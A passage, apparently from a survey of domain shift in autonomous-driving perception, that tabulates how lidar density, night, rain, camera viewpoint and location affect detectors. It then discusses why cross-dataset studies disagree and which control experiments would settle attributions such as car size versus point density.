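| Lidar density | Wei and colleagues thinned Waymo's scans and used distillation | SECOND-IoU, PV-RCNN | 3D AP on nuScenes | 32% and 24% of transfer loss |
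| Night | Sun and colleagues simulated it in CARLA | camera detector | mAP | −31.5 points |
| Night | Mallak and Maalouf changed the scenes in VISTA | BLIP-2 policy | success rate | −7.9 points on rural roads, +24.2 in the city |
| Rain | Sun and colleagues simulated it in CARLA | camera models | mAP; mIoU | −5.6; −29.0 points |
| Rain | Zhang, Abdulatif and colleagues trained on normal instead of mixed weather | RTNH (radar) | 3D AP in rain | −17.2 points on K-Radar, +4.5 on Bosch data |
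| Viewpoint | Embacher and colleagues moved simulated cameras | six camera detectors | mAP | transfer loss of 7.8 to 35.4 points |
| Viewpoint | Klinghoffer and colleagues raised the camera by 0.8 m | CVT | IoU | from 0.170 to 0.003 |
| Location, appearance | Qian and colleagues redrew Singapore in Boston's style | StreamPETR | mAP in Boston | 29% of the loss |
| Location, map | Wang, Rahmani and colleagues let the policy practise on Singapore's map | policy without cameras | success in Singapore | from 42% to over 90% |

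The studies agree that performance drops at night, except in VISTA's urban scenes. Sun and colleagues' detector lost 31.5 points of detection accuracy, and Mallak and Maalouf's models lost an average of 31.0 points in episode completion rate. The similar size of these drops is a coincidence, because the two metrics measure different things.

Rain is the most disputed factor, and part of the disagreement comes from comparing different quantities. Eskandar and colleagues' Kirkland test, for example, found a large total drop but almost no transfer loss. The two radar results, however, estimate the same quantity and still have opposite signs.

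The studies agree that changing the viewpoint harms detection, but they disagree on which part of the change matters most. The answer seems to depend on the detector. Bader and colleagues' results suggest that field of view matters most for BEVDet and position for PETR. For lidar, the dataset in *Perspective-Invariant 3D Object Detection* (2025) would allow a cleaner test than most. Its three platforms all carry 64-beam lidars with the same angular range, so neither the beam count nor the field of view changes with the platform.

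For location, appearance and road layout both have an effect in the expected direction, but we can't rank them from these results because the policy trained on Singapore's map takes no images as input and StreamPETR doesn't plan a path.

### Sources of disagreement

An imperfect tool can reverse the apparent sign of an effect. Wei and colleagues also tried to fill in the missing beams of KITTI scans that they had thinned to 32 beams. Interpolation lowered the AP from 65.9 to 54.6, and a neural network built for the task lowered it to 62.6. These results alone might suggest that denser scans hurt detection. An investigator can easily check this by running the same detector on KITTI's original scans, which contain the real beams.

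Two of Wang and colleagues' corrections for car size also had opposite effects when a detector trained on Waymo was tested on KITTI. The output transformation lowered PointRCNN's 3D AP on nearby cars from 13.1 to 3.9, while statistical normalization raised it to 48.7.

Differences in architecture may explain why the studies disagree about nuScenes and KITTI, where resizing helped PointRCNN in bird's-eye view but harmed the other two detectors. But the studies also differ in how the detectors were trained and which cars were counted. Running all three detectors on the same data would show whether architecture is responsible.

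Reversing the direction of transfer can change the size of a loss. SECOND-IoU loses 41.7 points when transferred from nuScenes to Waymo, and 17.6 from Waymo to nuScenes. A detector trained on nuScenes scores only 34.9 on nuScenes itself, so a transferred detector has far fewer points to lose there. An investigator can spot this by comparing the target-trained scores before comparing the losses.

The choice of metric can also change whether a correction appears to help or hurt. Resizing Waymo's cars for KITTI raises SECOND-IoU's 3D AP by 31.7 points at an IoU threshold of 0.7 but lowers it by 4.0 at 0.5. *Revisiting Cross-Domain Problem for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2024) criticises cross-domain studies for measuring only the overlap of the whole box, since errors in different dimensions don't matter equally. Reporting the errors in length, width, height and position separately, at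 two thresholds, would expose most disagreements of this kind.

Studies may also disagree because they change the same factor by different amounts. In the KITTI test, PointPillars has a transfer loss of 1.1 points when the lidar is thinned from 64 beams to 32, and 10.3 points when it is thinned to 16. The detectors tested by Yücedağ and by Eskandar and colleagues also lost far more at 16 beams than at 32. Researchers who stopped at 32 beams would conclude that lidar resolution is unimportant, while those who tested only 16 would conclude that it is a serious problem. Testing several values of the factor and plotting the effect resolves the disagreement.

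Finally, a correction may change several factors at once. Chen and Kuo (2026), in *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector*, trained CenterPoint on simulated scans of a Hannover intersection and tested it on real ones from roadside lidars. The simulated cars were too small and had about half as many laser points as real cars at the same distance. Correcting both raised the AP for cars by 6.6 or 6.7 points in each of three comparisons. Without a test of each correction on its own, we can't tell how much of the gain came from size and how much from density.

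A drop attributed to another factor can easily include the effect of different labelling rules. *An Empirical Study on Knowledge Transfer under Domain and Label Shifts* (2026) found lower accuracy on classes that the target's rules had split into finer ones or added than on unchanged classes. It also found that models without further training did well on broad classes but much worse on their subdivisions. Rescoring the model with the finer classes merged shows how much of the drop depends on the labels.

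### Checks that would settle a dispute

The first check is a control intervention, equivalent to a control re-rendering. For car size, an investigator could enlarge each Waymo car, shrink it back to its original size, and train the model on these scenes for as long as on the resized ones. If the score on nuScenes or KITTI changes, the extra training or the editing is responsible. For density, training with distillation on unthinned scans would show how much distillation helps when the density stays the same.

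With those controls in place, an investigator could determine whether the size or the density mismatch contributes more to the drop for a given dataset pair by applying the two-by-two design proposed for KITTI's test scans to the training scenes instead. KITTI to nuScenes would be the most informative pair because it has both mismatches.

Reversing a transfer tests whether the explanation works in both directions. If car size separates KITTI from Waymo, resizing should help each way, and for PointRCNN on nearby cars it recovers 56% of the loss into Waymo and 51% of the loss into KITTI. For density, the reverse test from nuScenes to Waymo requires thinning Waymo's test scans and training a new reference detector on equally thin Waymo scans. If density matters, the gap to that reference should be smaller than the original 41.7 points.

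A second architecture is most useful for checking an attribution when it handles the suspected factor differently from the first. SECOND-IoU and PV-RCNN both begin by sorting points into voxels, so their identical 69% from Waymo to KITTI could partly reflect a shared weakness. PointRCNN works on the points directly, so its 61% supports the role of car size more strongly than a similar result from a third voxel detector would.

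The hardest check is to predict an effect on a new pair of domains before measuring it. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) did something close to this. It trained a model on nuScenes to predict when camera and lidar disagree about an object, then ran it unchanged on KITTI and Waymo, where it reached 90 to 91% of the F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of models retrained there. In all three datasets, the most important factor was the number of laser points for objects within 10 m and distance for objects beyond 50 m. The paper explains disagreements between sensors rather than a drop between domains, but the same test would work for an attribution.

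Chen and Kuo's second site, an intersection in Los Angeles, provides a rougher test of the size explanation. The simulated trucks there were much too short, with a median length of 5.2 m instead of 7.8 m. Correcting size and density raised the AP for trucks by 6.4 points on validation data but didn't help with other vehicles, whose simulated sizes were closer to the real ones.

In their competition results, corrections for systematic differences between simulated and real scans typically kept between a quarter and three quarters of their validation gain on the hidden test labels. Choices fitted to the few objects in a validation set worsened the test score. A correction that recovers 60% of a loss on one pair could therefore recover much less on the next without disproving the explanation, but its effect should at least have the same sign wherever the mismatch is large.
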